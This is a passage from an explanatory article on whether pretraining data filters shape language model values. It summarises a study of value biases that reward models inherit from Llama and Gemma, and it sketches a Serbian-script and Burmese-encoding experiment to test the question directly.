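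This kind of repair works for text only if the developer still has what the filter removed. A developer who deliberately set aside non-English pages can add them later. But if the pipeline mislabelled a page or turned its letters into replacement characters, the developer may not know there is anything to add.

Some value differences persist through later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked.

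The researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The difference was moderate, and even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring words. The same difference appeared in the underlying Llama and Gemma models before any chatbot training.

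To see whether later training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Using more data reduced it, and about 100,000 pairs of answers shrank it substantially, but the same amount didn't close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Another team trained reward models with a different method on more than 630,000 pairs, and those built from Llama and Gemma still showed a large difference.

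This is the best evidence that values from early training can last, but it doesn't show where the difference came from. Meta and Google haven't published their training text, and the two model families differ in much more than their filters. For example, Google trained the smaller Gemma models to imitate a larger one. The difference is also between achievement and relationships, measured with English words, not between national cultures, so it can't show that a filter made a model more American or less Burmese.

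### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varies language identification or encoding errors and then measures a model's values. Pouget and colleagues varied a language filter but measured recognition, while Christian and colleagues compared the values of existing models. A direct test would have to combine the two approaches, and Serbian would be a good language for it.

A researcher could filter the same crawl twice, once with the old version of OpenLID that missed Serbian in Latin script and once with a better identifier. This would produce one corpus of Cyrillic pages and another with pages in both scripts. Serbian converts easily between the two, so the researcher could put all the text into Cyrillic before training a model on each corpus. The models would then differ in what they had read, not in which script they could read.

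Before any model is trained, Serbian speakers could read pages on the same topics from both scripts, without knowing which script each page was originally in, and record the position each writer takes. If the positions didn't differ between the scripts, there would be little reason to expect that losing the Latin-script text would change a model's values.

The two corpora should be the same size, because a model trained on more text may get a higher alignment score just by answering more consistently. The researcher would then train several models on each corpus and give them all the same chatbot training. Asking survey questions in Serbian before and after the chatbot training would show whether the models' values differed and whether the difference lasted. Separate factual questions about Serbia would show whether the models had lost knowledge.

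A similar test of encoding errors could use Burmese. One corpus would leave Zawgyi text as it is, and another would convert it to standard Unicode. A third would replace the Zawgyi pages with other Burmese text, which would help separate the effect of garbled text from that of missing text.

Small effects would be hard to detect. A researcher would need about 10,000 independent answers from the models trained on each corpus to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52% in the share of answers in favour of something. Detecting a shift of 0.7 points, as in the example with Northern Europe and Eastern Asia, would take about 80,000. Two models trained on the same corpus with different random starting points could easily differ by more than 0.7 points, and collecting more answers from each wouldn't help. Training more models would help, but it is the most expensive part of the experiment.
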